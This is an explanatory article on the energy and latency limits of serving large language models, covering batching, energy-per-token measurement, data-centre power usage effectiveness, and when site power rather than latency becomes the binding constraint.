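# Energy use of large-model inference as a limit on deployment, compared with latency

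## How a language model is served, timed and metered

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of one. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Inference means using the trained model to answer requests. Most inference runs in data centres on accelerators, chips built for the model's arithmetic. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or, at Google, tensor processing units (TPUs).

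A company that wants to serve a language model to more people may run into a limit on electric power, or its machines may be able to take on more work only by making everyone wait too long. The two limits are linked, because the settings that speed up an answer usually raise the energy used per token. Both matter more as the number of tokens grows. Google processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier, according to company figures cited in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (Niu, Sencer and colleagues, 2026).

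### From prompt to answer

A user who asks for a summary of a long document might send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a request of this size for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs.

The work begins with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. For every prompt token, each layer computes two sets of numbers, the keys and the values. The model uses these to relate later tokens to earlier ones, so the server stores them in the accelerator's memory, in the KV cache, instead of computing them again. For the 8,000-token prompt, the cache takes up about 280 megabytes. Prefill also produces the first token of the answer.

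The model then generates the remaining tokens during decode, one per step. At each step, the accelerator reads the weights and the cache, and the server adds the new token's keys and values to the cache. The steps cannot run in parallel because each token depends on the one before it.

Prefill and decode load different parts of the chip. An accelerator can calculate only with numbers it has fetched from memory, so either its rate of arithmetic or its memory bandwidth (bytes fetched per second) can limit its speed. Engineers describe this with the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to inference. In this model, the attainable rate of calculation is either the chip's peak rate or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the task performs per byte fetched, whichever is lower.

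By Epoch AI's hardware figures, the rack can perform 720 quadrillion operations and fetch 576 terabytes from memory per second, so it needs about 1,250 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Decode for a single user involves only about four operations per byte, because the model performs one multiplication and one addition with each weight, and each weight occupies half a byte. In prefill, the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for many prompt tokens. For 100 prompts of 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI's formulas give about 100 milliseconds (ms) of arithmetic and 1 ms of data movement.

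Arithmetic usually limits prefill, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode. However, *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports that memory and synchronisation delays, rather than arithmetic, limited prefill on an 8-billion-weight model at small batch sizes. It also finds that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, spend a larger share of their time in decode.

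Chip design has historically favoured prefill. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening. Epoch AI's more recent estimates for the world's installed chips show bandwidth growing faster than arithmetic, at 4.1-fold a year compared with 3.4-fold. Either way, decode today leaves most of the arithmetic capacity idle unless the server does more computation with each byte it fetches.

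### Why servers batch requests

Fetching all the weights to write one token for one person is wasteful. Servers therefore process many requests together, and a single reading of the weights serves all of them. The number of requests in the group is the batch size. Niu and colleagues express the saving in a short formula for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The bytes that the accelerator must read per output token are

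W/B + K × L

where W is the size of the weights, B the batch size, K the size of the cache entry for one token, and L the number of earlier tokens to which the model refers back. Doubling the batch halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged, because each request has its own cache. The researchers compared the formula with hardware readings for three models on one type of Nvidia chip, and the two differed by less than 0.2% on average.

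The second term explains why batching helps less with long conversations. It also explains why the step that reads the cache remains limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes.

CLOVA (2025), the AI brand of the Korean internet company NAVER, identifies two limits on batch size: memory, which the caches of many users eventually fill, and the operator's promises about waiting time. Within those limits, serving software keeps the batch as full as possible by re-forming it at every decode step, a practice called continuous batching, so that a new request can immediately replace a finished one. Some operators also run prefill and decode on separate servers. Others use the idle arithmetic units during decode to start processing the next users' prompts.

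### Measures of speed

Users of a chat service notice two kinds of waiting. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and seeing the answer begin. It includes prefill. SemiAnalysis, a firm that runs a public benchmark of inference hardware, points out that it also includes any time the request spends in a queue. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after the first. Its inverse is the speed per user, so a gap of 20 ms means 50 tokens per second.

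A latency target sets a maximum for one or both of these waits. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, has an interactive test with the model Llama 2 70B that allows 450 ms to the first token and 40 ms per token thereafter (Lee, Jeun and colleagues, 2026, *A2Optimizer*). The limits apply at the 99th percentile, so at most one request in a hundred may exceed them. At those limits, a 500-token answer would take a little over 20 seconds, nearly all of it decode. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as a rough minimum for acceptable service.

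Reasoning models may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before the first one the user sees, and Ma and Patterson include that reasoning in the time to first token. A long delay caused by slow decode can then look like slow prefill. For an AI agent that works through many steps on its own, or a batch of documents due by morning, often only the time to completion matters.

The operator watches a different number. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that the machines produce for all users together, and it largely determines how much each token costs to make. Batching raises throughput and slows each user down. The online explainer *Inference Arithmetic* supplies figures for a small example. A model has 69.3 gigabytes of weights, the caches of 64 users add 16.1 gigabytes, and the hardware fetches 6.7 terabytes per second. If memory bandwidth alone sets the pace, the results for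 decode are these:

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Time per output token | Speed per user | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6 GB | 10.4 ms | 96 tokens/s | 96 tokens/s |
| 64 | 85.4 GB | 12.75 ms | 78 tokens/s | about 5,000 tokens/s |

When 64 users share the machine, each gets tokens about a fifth more slowly than a lone user would, but the machine produces about 52 times as many tokens per second in total.

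In Epoch AI's example, throughput on the rack rises with batch size until the batch reaches roughly 870 users, when the arithmetic units are fully occupied. Doubling the batch to 1,740 users would halve each user's speed without raising total throughput. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, throughput stops rising much earlier, at about 130 users. These figures come from formulas that overestimated performance fivefold on average when Epoch AI compared them with benchmark runs. In the best fit, the chips used only 30% of their rated bandwidth.

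Benchmarks of real systems show the same trade-off, and it is steeper at the fast end. For Nvidia's B300 chip, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* gives 11,971 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 151 tokens per second, and 3,689 when each receives 223. Raising the speed per user by nearly half therefore cuts throughput by more than two thirds. The throughput figures probably include prompt tokens as well as output, so they are not comparable with those in the table above, but they still show throughput falling as speed per user rises.

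### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts, or joules per second. Energy is the total used over a period. Grid connections and cooling systems limit power, while electricity is billed mostly by energy use, in watt-hours. One watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so a 1,000-token answer at one joule per token uses 1,000 joules, or about 0.28 watt-hours.

Dividing power by throughput gives the energy per token. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 27 billion weights on a server with two recent Nvidia GPUs. Under heavy load, the server drew 1,375 watts and produced 1,494 tokens per second, or 0.92 joules per token. The inverse ratio gives tokens per second per megawatt, so at one joule per token, a megawatt supports a million tokens per second.

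Lowering a GPU's power cap can either save or waste energy, because the GPU draws less power but may run for longer. When Luo and colleagues lowered the cap on each GPU from 400 to 300 watts while the model worked on one mathematics problem at a time, throughput fell by a factor of 3.1 and the energy per token rose 2.5-fold. With several requests in the batch, the same change reduced the energy per token by about 4%.

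### Where the meter sits

A figure for energy per token is hard to interpret without knowing which equipment was metered. The narrowest common measurement boundary is the accelerator board, which has built-in counters that software can read directly. The server boundary adds the CPUs, main memory, fans and power-supply losses. The site boundary adds cooling, lighting and the losses between the grid connection and the servers.

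A server uses much more energy than its GPUs alone, and many published figures underestimate the difference. While a coding agent ran on the server that Luo and colleagues tested, the whole machine drew 1,406 watts on average, of which the two GPUs drew 785, the CPUs 333 and the main memory 14. The remaining 274 watts went mostly to fans and power conversion, though the split between them is an estimate. Across all their tests, measuring only the GPUs would have missed 41 to 45% of the server's energy use.

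That share is for one server, which has two large processors for only two GPUs, so it can't serve as a fixed correction for other machines. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) puts whole-platform power at 1.5 to 2.5 times accelerator power for servers with a single GPU. Figures in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) imply a lower ratio of about 1.4 for Google's servers in active use.

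The Google researchers also count idle machines, which a laboratory test leaves out. An operator keeps spare capacity switched on for surges in traffic and for breakdowns, partly so that users do not have to wait. The median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. Active accelerators accounted for 58% of that energy, processors and main memory for 25%, idle machines for 10% and site overhead for 8%. A narrower method, closer to earlier studies, gave 0.10 watt-hours for the same product. Most of the difference comes from what each method counts, but the narrower method also drew its sample from the most efficient tenth of data centres. Even the broader method excludes training, the user's own device and the networks outside Google's control.

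The industry uses power usage effectiveness (PUE) to relate the energy used by servers to the energy used by the whole site. Despite its name, PUE is a ratio of energies. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026), defines it as the total energy a data centre consumes over twelve months divided by the energy its computing, storage and network equipment consumes over the same period. The ideal value is 1.0. At 1.2, the site uses another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for cooling and other overhead for every kilowatt-hour this equipment uses.

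PUE varies with the age and size of the site. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.52 across the facilities in its survey, or 1.36 when larger facilities are given more weight, and says that new sites often report 1.3 or less. Google reports 1.09 for its own fleet in 2025. In the server that Luo and colleagues tested under heavy load, each joule used by the GPUs corresponds to about 1.7 joules used by the whole server. The whole site then uses about 1.9 joules at Google's PUE, or 2.6 at the survey average of 1.52.

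Power usage effectiveness (PUE) counts fans and conversion losses inside a server as computing, so a site with an excellent PUE can still send much of its limited power to something other than accelerators. PUE is also a yearly average, whereas a grid connection limits the draw at every moment, including the hottest afternoon, when cooling needs the most power.

Some analysts calculate energy per token from the power a site must set aside rather than the power its chips draw. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* distinguishes the two methods. One divides the facility's whole power budget, including cooling and power delivery, by the token rate, and is better for estimating how many tokens a site can serve from a fixed grid connection. The other uses readings taken from the accelerators during the run, and is better for measuring how efficiently the chips themselves work.

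## What it means for power to bind before latency

An operator with a site full of accelerators must choose how to run them. Besides the batch size, which trades throughput against speed per user, the operator can set the chips' clock speed. A lower clock speed saves power and may or may not cost output. Suppose that at a given setting each chip produces q tokens per second, draws p watts (including its share of the server and the cooling) and leaves a gap of t milliseconds between one user's tokens. The site has N chips, a power limit of P watts and a latency target of T milliseconds. The operator picks a setting and a number of chips, n, to

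maximise n × q

subject to n ≤ N, n × p ≤ P and t ≤ T.

Output also can't exceed user demand. Pyltsov and Zeng (2026), in *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute*, solve a fuller version of this problem, with several sites, several kinds of request and a model of the electric grid. They maximise the value of the requests served minus the cost of serving them, and let one site run different chips at different settings.

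### Binding, slack and scarcity value

A limit binds if relaxing it would allow more output, and otherwise it is slack. If users are waiting and only one setting meets the latency target, a site with N chips and available power P can run N or P/p chips, whichever is fewer, where p is the power each chip draws at that setting. Power binds when P/p is smaller, and some chips stay off. If N is smaller, the number of chips binds and some power goes unused.

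A power cap is binding only if it slows the work, and a GPU can reach its cap without slowing down. In the power-cap test by Luo and colleagues, each GPU drew about 420 watts while it worked on a single problem, so caps of 500 and 600 watts had no effect. A 400-watt cap reduced the draw, and the GPUs used all the power it allowed, but the server still produced about 48 tokens per second because memory bandwidth limited its speed. Of the caps tested, only the 300-watt one was binding.

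The shadow price, or scarcity value, of an input is the extra profit from one more unit of it. It is zero when some of the input is left unused. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) defines the shadow price in model serving as the cost of one additional unit of load. *Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving* (2026) uses such prices to decide within milliseconds which device should take a request. A high price on a device signals that congestion is coming, and a low one signals spare capacity.

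Scarcity value is separate from the electricity bill. A site with power to spare still pays for every kilowatt-hour, and in Pyltsov and Zeng's model, energy makes up almost all of the price of a request in normal hours. When the site reaches its power limit and has to turn work away, the scarcity value of site power is added to that price.

The simulation has three sites, each with a power limit of 25 megawatts (MW), serving Llama 3.1 70B on Nvidia H100 GPUs. In one run, 60% of the GPUs at one site fail for six hours. That site draws only 7.66 MW at the peak hour, which is below its power limit, so the scarcity value belongs to the GPUs. In another run, all the GPUs work, but the site's power limit falls from 25 to 10 MW. The site then draws exactly 10 MW, and the scarcity value belongs to power. Customers would find it hard to tell the two events apart, because in both, prices rise and some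 requests go unserved.

The power cut also creates a shortage of chips elsewhere. Conversations from the affected region have to stay at the local site because the network delay to the other two exceeds their limit of 50 milliseconds (ms), so power binds for them. Coding-agent requests and offline jobs can move, but they fill the GPUs at the other sites, and chips then become the main constraint on that work.

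The simulation is a small demonstration, and one of its assumptions rules out site power as the binding limit in normal hours. Pyltsov and Zeng set the number of GPUs at each site by dividing the site's power by the maximum draw per GPU, including cooling, so the GPUs can't exceed the site's power limit.

### A requirement on each answer, a total for all of them

A power limit applies to total power use, so the operator can shift power from one group of users to another as long as the total stays the same. A latency target must be met for each response, or for 95% or 99% of responses, and a fast answer for one user does not make up for a slow answer to another.

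Latency and power therefore enter the calculation at different points. In Pyltsov and Zeng's model, the latency target first rules out every setting with a gap of more than 30 ms for conversations or 50 ms for coding agents. It rules out nothing for offline jobs. The limits on chips and power then apply to the total that the remaining settings use. The latency target affects how much chip time and energy each answer takes, but it isn't used up as more users arrive, whereas chips and power can run out.

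Targets for how long users wait for an answer to start have a similar effect. Requests arrive irregularly, so a server that is busy all the time will keep some of them waiting. For 95% of conversations to start within one second, the GPUs in the model can be busy at most 85% of the time. Coding agents can wait ten seconds, so GPUs serving them can be busy up to 98% of the time. The spare GPUs stay switched on and draw 0.12 kilowatts (kW) each while idle.

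An operator can meet an energy budget by postponing work, but a power cap applies at every instant, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *PowerSlider*, a system for serving models under changing power caps. They propose making latency more flexible than the power cap. Under their "Flex" contract, a customer accepts answers that take up to a stated multiple of the normal time, for up to a stated share of a power emergency. With a multiple of 2 and a share of 0.4, answers may take up to twice as long for up to 40% of the emergency. This gives the operator a budget of extra latency to use when power is shortest.

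### Three meanings of "before"

The claim that power binds before latency may be about the number of users, the strictness of the target or the date.

Suppose the latency target stays fixed as users arrive. The batch on each machine grows until the gap between tokens reaches the target, and the operator then switches on another machine. In this sense latency nearly always comes first, because single machines reach their target long before the site runs out of anything. But the site can keep adding machines until it runs out of chips or power, so the useful comparison is between those two.

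A machine can run out of memory before its batches are large enough to reach the latency target. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when DeepSeek R1 ran on eight Nvidia B200 chips, efficiency was still improving at the largest batch that fitted in memory. If the latency target permits that batch, latency is not the binding limit, because relaxing the target would not make room for a larger one.

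If the number of users stays fixed and the latency target tightens, batches shrink, more machines have to run, and the power needed for the same number of tokens rises. The target can keep tightening until the site reaches its power limit or the hardware reaches its top speed, since a server can't generate tokens faster for each of many users than it does for a single user. In the small example in the previous section, a single user waits 10.4 ms per token, and a larger grid connection would not bring that machine down to 5 ms. Power binds first if the operator runs out of it at a target of 15 ms, while latency binds first if the operator reaches 10.4 ms with power to spare.

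Over time, the order in which limits bind depends on how long each input takes to obtain. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026), a position paper, puts a hardware generation at 18 to 36 months and the permitting and construction of large additions to the grid at 5 to 10 years. A company could be short of chips this year and short of power in two years, or short of power only on summer afternoons, when the grid operator asks large customers to cut back.

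### How a latency target can make power bind

A tight latency target can itself cause a site to run out of power. *AI Inference-Aware Optimal Power Flow* (Ma, Qiu and Liu, 2026) defines a replica as one copy of a model and the group of chips it runs on. An active replica draws a fixed amount of power plus an amount that grows with the tokens it produces. A tighter limit on the gap between tokens reduces what each replica can produce, so the operator needs more active replicas, and therefore more fixed power, for the same output. The paper simulates the grid in the eastern United States, using a model with 405 billion weights on groups of eight H100s. In the simulation, loosening the limit for interactive requests reduced both the number of active replicas and the cost of running the power system.

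An example with invented round numbers illustrates how this can change the binding limit. Each active replica draws 4 kW plus 1 joule per token, and replicas that are switched off draw nothing. Users want 10 million tokens per second.

| | Relaxed target | Tight target |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per replica | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Power per replica | 8 kW | 5 kW |
| Energy per token | 2 J | 5 J |
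| Replicas needed | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Power needed | 20 MW | 50 MW |

A site with 12,000 replicas and a 40 MW connection can serve all its demand under the relaxed latency target, with replicas and power to spare. Under the tight target, it would need 50 MW to do so. With 40 MW it can run only 8,000 replicas, so it turns away a fifth of the demand while 4,000 replicas stand idle. Power is binding because another megawatt would let the site serve 200,000 more tokens per second, whereas another replica would add no capacity. The latency target is also binding, because relaxing it would let the site serve all the demand without more power.

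In the same table, the tight target raises the power needed for a given number of tokens but lowers the power that each replica draws, from 8 kW to 5 kW. A 40 MW site can therefore run 5,000 replicas at the relaxed target and 8,000 at the tight one. An operator with 7,000 replicas and more demand than it can serve runs out of power first at the relaxed target, but runs out of replicas first at the tight one.

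Chung and colleagues found that larger batches raised a GPU's power draw but cut its energy per token by a factor of three to five. An operator that shrinks its batches to answer faster therefore needs more chips and more power for the same output, but its need for chips grows faster because each chip draws less power. A tight latency target met this way makes power the binding limit only if the operator has spare chips. Raising clock speeds, by contrast, increases the power draw of every chip.

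### The Token Production Function

The position paper on energy-to-token production offers a general formula for the output of a site, the Token Production Function:

tokens per second = min(K/c, P/e) × U

K is the number of operations the chips can perform per second and c is the number of operations per token, so K/c is the most tokens per second the chips could produce. P is the power that reaches the computing equipment, which is the site's power divided by its PUE, and e is the energy per token, so P/e is the most tokens per second the power could support. U is a utilisation factor between 0 and 1 that accounts for losses such as queues, uneven arrivals and spare capacity, and the paper reports an observed range of 0.3 to 0.7. The paper defines c and e for a fixed answer quality and latency target, so changing the latency target changes both ratios.

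A site with 100 MW and a PUE of 1.25 would have 80 MW for computing. At 2 joules per token, that could support 40 million tokens per second. If the chips could produce 50 million, power would be the tighter limit, and a utilisation of 0.6 would bring output down to 24 million. Halving the energy per token, with nothing else changed, would raise the power limit to 80 million, but output would rise only to 30 million because the chips would then be the tighter limit.

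The formula assumes that chips and power are used in a fixed ratio, so more of one cannot replace the other. The paper presents this as a short-run approximation, which seems fair, although operators can trade one for the other to some extent by running more chips at lower clock speeds. Under the formula, either chips or power is also the tighter limit at every hour, even in quiet hours when output is low only because the site has too few users.

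To find which ceiling is lower, the paper compares two ratios, P/K and e/c, both in joules per operation. It classes the site as short of power if P/K is smaller than e/c, and as short of computing capacity if P/K is larger.

The paper's worked example is an H100 running a "65B-class" model (about 65 billion weights). The chip draws about 700 watts and can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second. Dividing the power by that rate gives P/K, about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists 700 watts and 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, which supports both inputs. The paper assumes the model uses 3.5 joules and 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so e/c, the energy divided by the operations, is about 9 picojoules. Since 0.7 is far below 9, the chip counts as power-bound under the paper's test.

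This conclusion does not follow. Suppose that a meter on a working machine reads P watts and the machine produces Q tokens per second. Its energy per token, e, is then P/Q. The rate at which it actually calculates, K, is c × Q. Therefore

P/K = P/(c × Q) = e/c

and the two ratios are equal whatever is holding the machine back. It could be a power cap, slow memory or a lack of users. Chung and colleagues use the same identity in another form when they show that throughput divided by power is work divided by energy. If both power and throughput are measured values, the test always ends in a tie.

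Using the peak rate instead of the actual one does not make the test more informative. No chip calculates faster than its peak, so P/K never exceeds e/c and the test always indicates a shortage of power. The gap between the two ratios measures how busy the arithmetic units are. At 700 watts and 3.5 joules per token, the H100 in the example produces 200 tokens per second and performs 8 × 10^13 operations per second, which is 8% of its peak. This is normal for decode, where memory bandwidth limits speed. Determining whether chips or power is in short supply requires the number of chips the operator owns and the power the site can supply, and the example includes neither.

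The example also contains an arithmetic slip. The paper estimates operations per token as twice the number of weights, so its figure of 4 × 10^11 operations implies a model with 200 billion weights, about three times the size of the 65-billion-weight model it names. With 65 billion weights, the figure would be 1.3 × 10^11 operations per token, and e/c would be about 27 picojoules. The conclusion would be the same, but the gap between the two ratios would triple.

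The paper uses the H100 to show how much the result depends on the choice of K, saying that the same chip can be power-bound with the peak rate and compute-bound with the realised rate. The example falls a little short of showing this switch. It assumes that realised throughput is 5 to 10 times below peak, which would raise P/K to between 3.5 and 7 picojoules, still less than 9. For comparisons between studies, the paper recommends the realised rate, reported with the batch size, the context length and the boundary of the energy measurement. This is good practice for reporting energy use, but in this test it leads directly to the tie.

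The comparison works if P is the power the site could supply rather than the power it draws. P/K then exceeds e/c whenever the site has spare power. But an operator can check for spare power by comparing the meter reading with the grid contract, without counting operations.

### Counting chips against site power

A simpler test is to multiply the number of installed chips by the power each one draws, including overheads, and compare the result with the site's power limit. The operator is short of power if the result is above the limit, and short of chips if it is below the limit but users are still waiting.

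At 1.7 kW per chip, a 100 MW site can run about 58,800 chips. An owner of 70,000 chips would need 119 MW and is short of power, while an owner of 50,000 would use 85 MW and is short of chips. Both could use the same hardware, serve the same model to the same latency target and measure the same energy per token, so a reader couldn't tell from this information which owner is short of power.

The answer depends heavily on the chip. SemiAnalysis estimates an all-in figure for each model, which adds a share of the host processor, networking and cooling to the chip's own rating. For the H100 it is 1.37 kW. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives 1.87 kW for a newer generation, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 2.12 kW for the one after it. On a 100 MW site, the results are these:

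| Chip | All-in power | Chips the site can run | Owner of 50,000 is short of | Owner of 70,000 is short of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.37 kW | about 73,000 | chips | chips |
| GB200 | 1.87 kW | about 53,500 | chips | power |
| GB300 | 2.12 kW | about 47,200 | power | power |

An operator that replaces 50,000 H100s with the same number of GB300s goes from a shortage of chips to a shortage of power, but it may still serve far more users. SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt* points out that a system with more output per megawatt produces more from the same grid connection, even if each chip draws more power.

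The least reliable input to the test is the power draw per chip. All-in figures are meant for planning, and chips often draw less. If the chips in the 1.7 kW example never drew more than 80% of that amount, the site could run about 73,500 of them, and the owner of 70,000 would have enough power. An average reading isn't enough, because rare bursts set a cluster's peak power, as Li and colleagues found in a simulation using recorded request traffic. The test should use the most power the chips draw together at the batch sizes the latency target permits.

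Operators can also change how much power their chips draw by adjusting the clock speed. Li and colleagues ran a model with 34 billion weights on Nvidia's older A100 chip at a range of clock speeds. In batches of up to 128 requests, raising the clock speed above 57% of its normal maximum hardly improved throughput, because memory bandwidth was the limit. In batches of 256 or more, throughput rose almost in proportion to clock speed up to the maximum. A site that runs small batches to keep its answers fast may therefore be able to use much less power with little loss of throughput, but a site that runs large batches may not.

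To run all 70,000 chips on 100 MW, the owner would have to limit each to 1.43 kW, 16% less than the assumed 1.7 kW. PowerSlider handled cuts of that size with almost no loss. For models that answer without long reasoning, every class of request still met its target after a 60% cut in serving power. Under a heavy load of reasoning requests, PowerSlider served 78% of online requests on time after a 30% cut, compared with 48% for the best of five rival systems. In the standard traffic mix, however, 30% of requests came under the Flex contract and another 40% had up to a day to finish, so a service whose customers all expect immediate answers would have less room to cut power.

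## How much energy a token and an answer take

A power limit caps the joules a site can use each second, so the number of people it can serve depends on the energy each answer takes. That energy is the number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token, which is usually higher in longer answers.

### What sets the energy of a token

The byte formula in the first section divides the model's weights among the requests in a batch and adds each request's own KV cache. Niu and colleagues turn it into a formula for energy by adding the time each token takes. They call the result the Token-Energy Law:

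e = α × W/B + β × K × (L + 1) + γ × τ + c

The table defines the symbols and gives example values. The four coefficients are the fitted values for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on Nvidia's GH200 chip. The other inputs are round numbers of about the right size.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | energy per output token | to be calculated |
| W | size of the weights | 14 GB |
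| B | average number of requests that receive a token at each step | 12 |
| K | size of the cache entry for one token | 60 kilobytes |
| L | earlier tokens to which the model refers back | 6,000 |
| τ | decode time divided by the tokens produced for all users | 10 ms ÷ 12 = 0.83 ms |
| α | joules per gigabyte of weights | 0.119 |
| β | joules per gigabyte of cache | 0.180 |
| γ | joules per second of decode time (watts) | 140 |
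| c | fixed energy per token | 0.012 J |

The "+ 1" accounts for writing the new token's entry to the cache. Each token's share of the weights is 14/12, or 1.17 GB, which adds 0.139 joules. Its 0.36 GB of cache adds 0.065 joules, and the time adds 0.116 joules. With the fixed amount, the total is about 0.33 joules. Niu and colleagues measured 0.323 joules for this model at the same batch size and 6,144 earlier tokens.

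The time term covers the energy the GPU uses regardless of how many bytes it moves, so anything that makes the GPU wait raises the energy per token. On the newer GB300 chip, the energy per gigabyte hardly changes, but γ rises to about 200 watts, so waiting uses more energy.

In one of the team's measurements, the energy per token rose from 0.323 to 0.609 joules when the history grew from 6,144 to 10,240 tokens. At 60 kilobytes per token, reading the longer cache accounts for only about 0.04 joules of the increase. Most of it came from steps taking longer. By default, the serving software replays recorded sequences of GPU instructions for up to 8,192 tokens, and beyond that length it apparently fell back to a slower method.

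To test the law, Niu and colleagues fitted the coefficients on some combinations of batch size and history, then used them to estimate the energy of other combinations. Over 374 test runs, with three models and two types of chip, the average estimate for every test condition was within 3.73% of the measured value. The largest error came from applying one GPU's coefficients to a second GPU of the same type. Both bytes and time are necessary for this accuracy. On the GB300, the largest error for each model rose to between 28 and 35% without time, and to between 11 and 29% without bytes.

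The law fits closely partly because it uses the measured decode time as an input. An operator planning a new service would need to forecast speed separately before using the law to estimate energy. The tests also covered only GPU boards during decode, and only dense models of up to about 14 billion weights.

Many large models, including Google's Gemini, have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the weights. Two requests in a batch may need different weights, so the model can't simply share one reading of W among all B requests. Niu and colleagues say that extending the law to these models would require a new way of counting bytes, not just refitted coefficients.

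### Longer answers and costlier tokens

Chung and colleagues measured a much wider range of systems, covering 46 models, seven tasks and 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. The tasks included chat, graduate-level science problems, code completion, and work with images and video. They used production serving software and measured the GPUs' energy use while the batch was full. They compared tasks using each model's most efficient settings on the B200.

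Reasoning models working on science problems used 4,625 joules per response on average, about 25 times the 184 joules of a chat response. They wrote about ten times as many tokens, and each token also took more energy. Qwen 3 32B can answer with or without reasoning, so it allows a comparison with the same weights on the same chip:

| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Chat | Problem solving with reasoning |
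|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token at a batch size of 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per token at the largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per response | 95 J | 2,192 J |

The 23-fold difference in energy per response is the product of three factors. The reasoning responses had 11 times as many tokens. At equal batch size, each token took 1.5 times the energy, because the model had to read a longer cache. The longer caches also filled the memory and cut the largest batch to a quarter, which raised the energy per token by a further factor of 1.4.

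Energy per token also rises within a single long answer. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) tested four models on answers of up to 128,000 tokens. Energy per token was 2.0 to 4.9 times as high in the last 8,000 tokens as in the first 8,000. As the requests' caches grew, the number of requests running at once fell to 19–37% of its initial level, while the GPUs still drew at least 78% of their initial power.

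Model design also changes the energy per token. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token needed 3.56 times less energy per token than the dense model with 32 billion weights. A larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for each token, needed more energy per token than the dense model because it takes several GPUs to hold all its weights.

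Questions about images used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token as text-only questions, and questions about video used 1.3 to 15 times as much. For a small model with 8 billion weights, the CPUs that prepare the images could not keep up, so batches stayed small and the GPU was underused.

### Energy for a given quality of answer

A small model that answers briefly uses little energy but may be wrong, so a fair comparison has to include answer quality. Yang and Armour, at the University of Oxford, measured the GPU energy that 86 openly available model versions used on seven benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and other skills. Some models can run with their thinking mode on or off, which brought the total to 134 configurations. The servers always had requests waiting, so batches stayed as full as the software allowed.

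The main comparison covers 82 configurations, divided into three groups by the memory they need. Only 21 were on the frontier, meaning that no other configuration in their group scored higher without using more energy, or used less energy without scoring lower. For the other 61, the lowest-energy alternative with at least the same score typically used 2.6 to 4.8 times less energy, depending on the group. In the most extreme case, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with thinking on scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours (Wh), averaged across the benchmarks, while Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B with thinking off scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh.

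Some of that gap comes from thinking. In 44 comparisons using the same weights and hardware, turning thinking on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points, though the score fell in eight of them. The study probably understates the benefit because it capped the length of answers, and thinking raised the share that reached the cap from 3% to 17%. When Yang and Armour raised the cap for four models, scores on a mathematics competition rose by 7 to 25 points, and the models used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy.

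The 3.7-fold and 25-fold figures come from different comparisons. Yang and Armour gave the same questions to the same model with thinking on and off, while Chung and colleagues compared hard science problems with everyday chat. Luo and colleagues found an even smaller effect. On two sets of mathematics problems, thinking raised the number of tokens by 21% and 75% and left the energy per token almost unchanged. Their model generated thousands of tokens on the harder problems even with thinking off, and it handled one problem at a time, so longer answers could not reduce the batch size.

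An operator can also save energy by storing a model's weights in fewer bits, without changing its behaviour much. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of models, with one of each pair in the usual 16-bit format and the other in FP8, an 8-bit format. FP8 cut GPU energy by 27% on average, and the median score changed by only 0.15 points. The Token-Energy Law suggests why the saving is well short of half. In the worked example, halving the weight bytes would save about 0.07 of the 0.33 joules, before counting any gain in speed.

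This result applies to busy servers. With 8 to 16 requests in a batch, Chung and colleagues found that FP8 used more energy in all seven of their comparisons, by a median of 30%, because the format requires extra conversion steps and leaves more of the chip idle. With 65 to 256 requests, FP8 used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons. A service that keeps its batches small for speed may therefore save no energy by using FP8.

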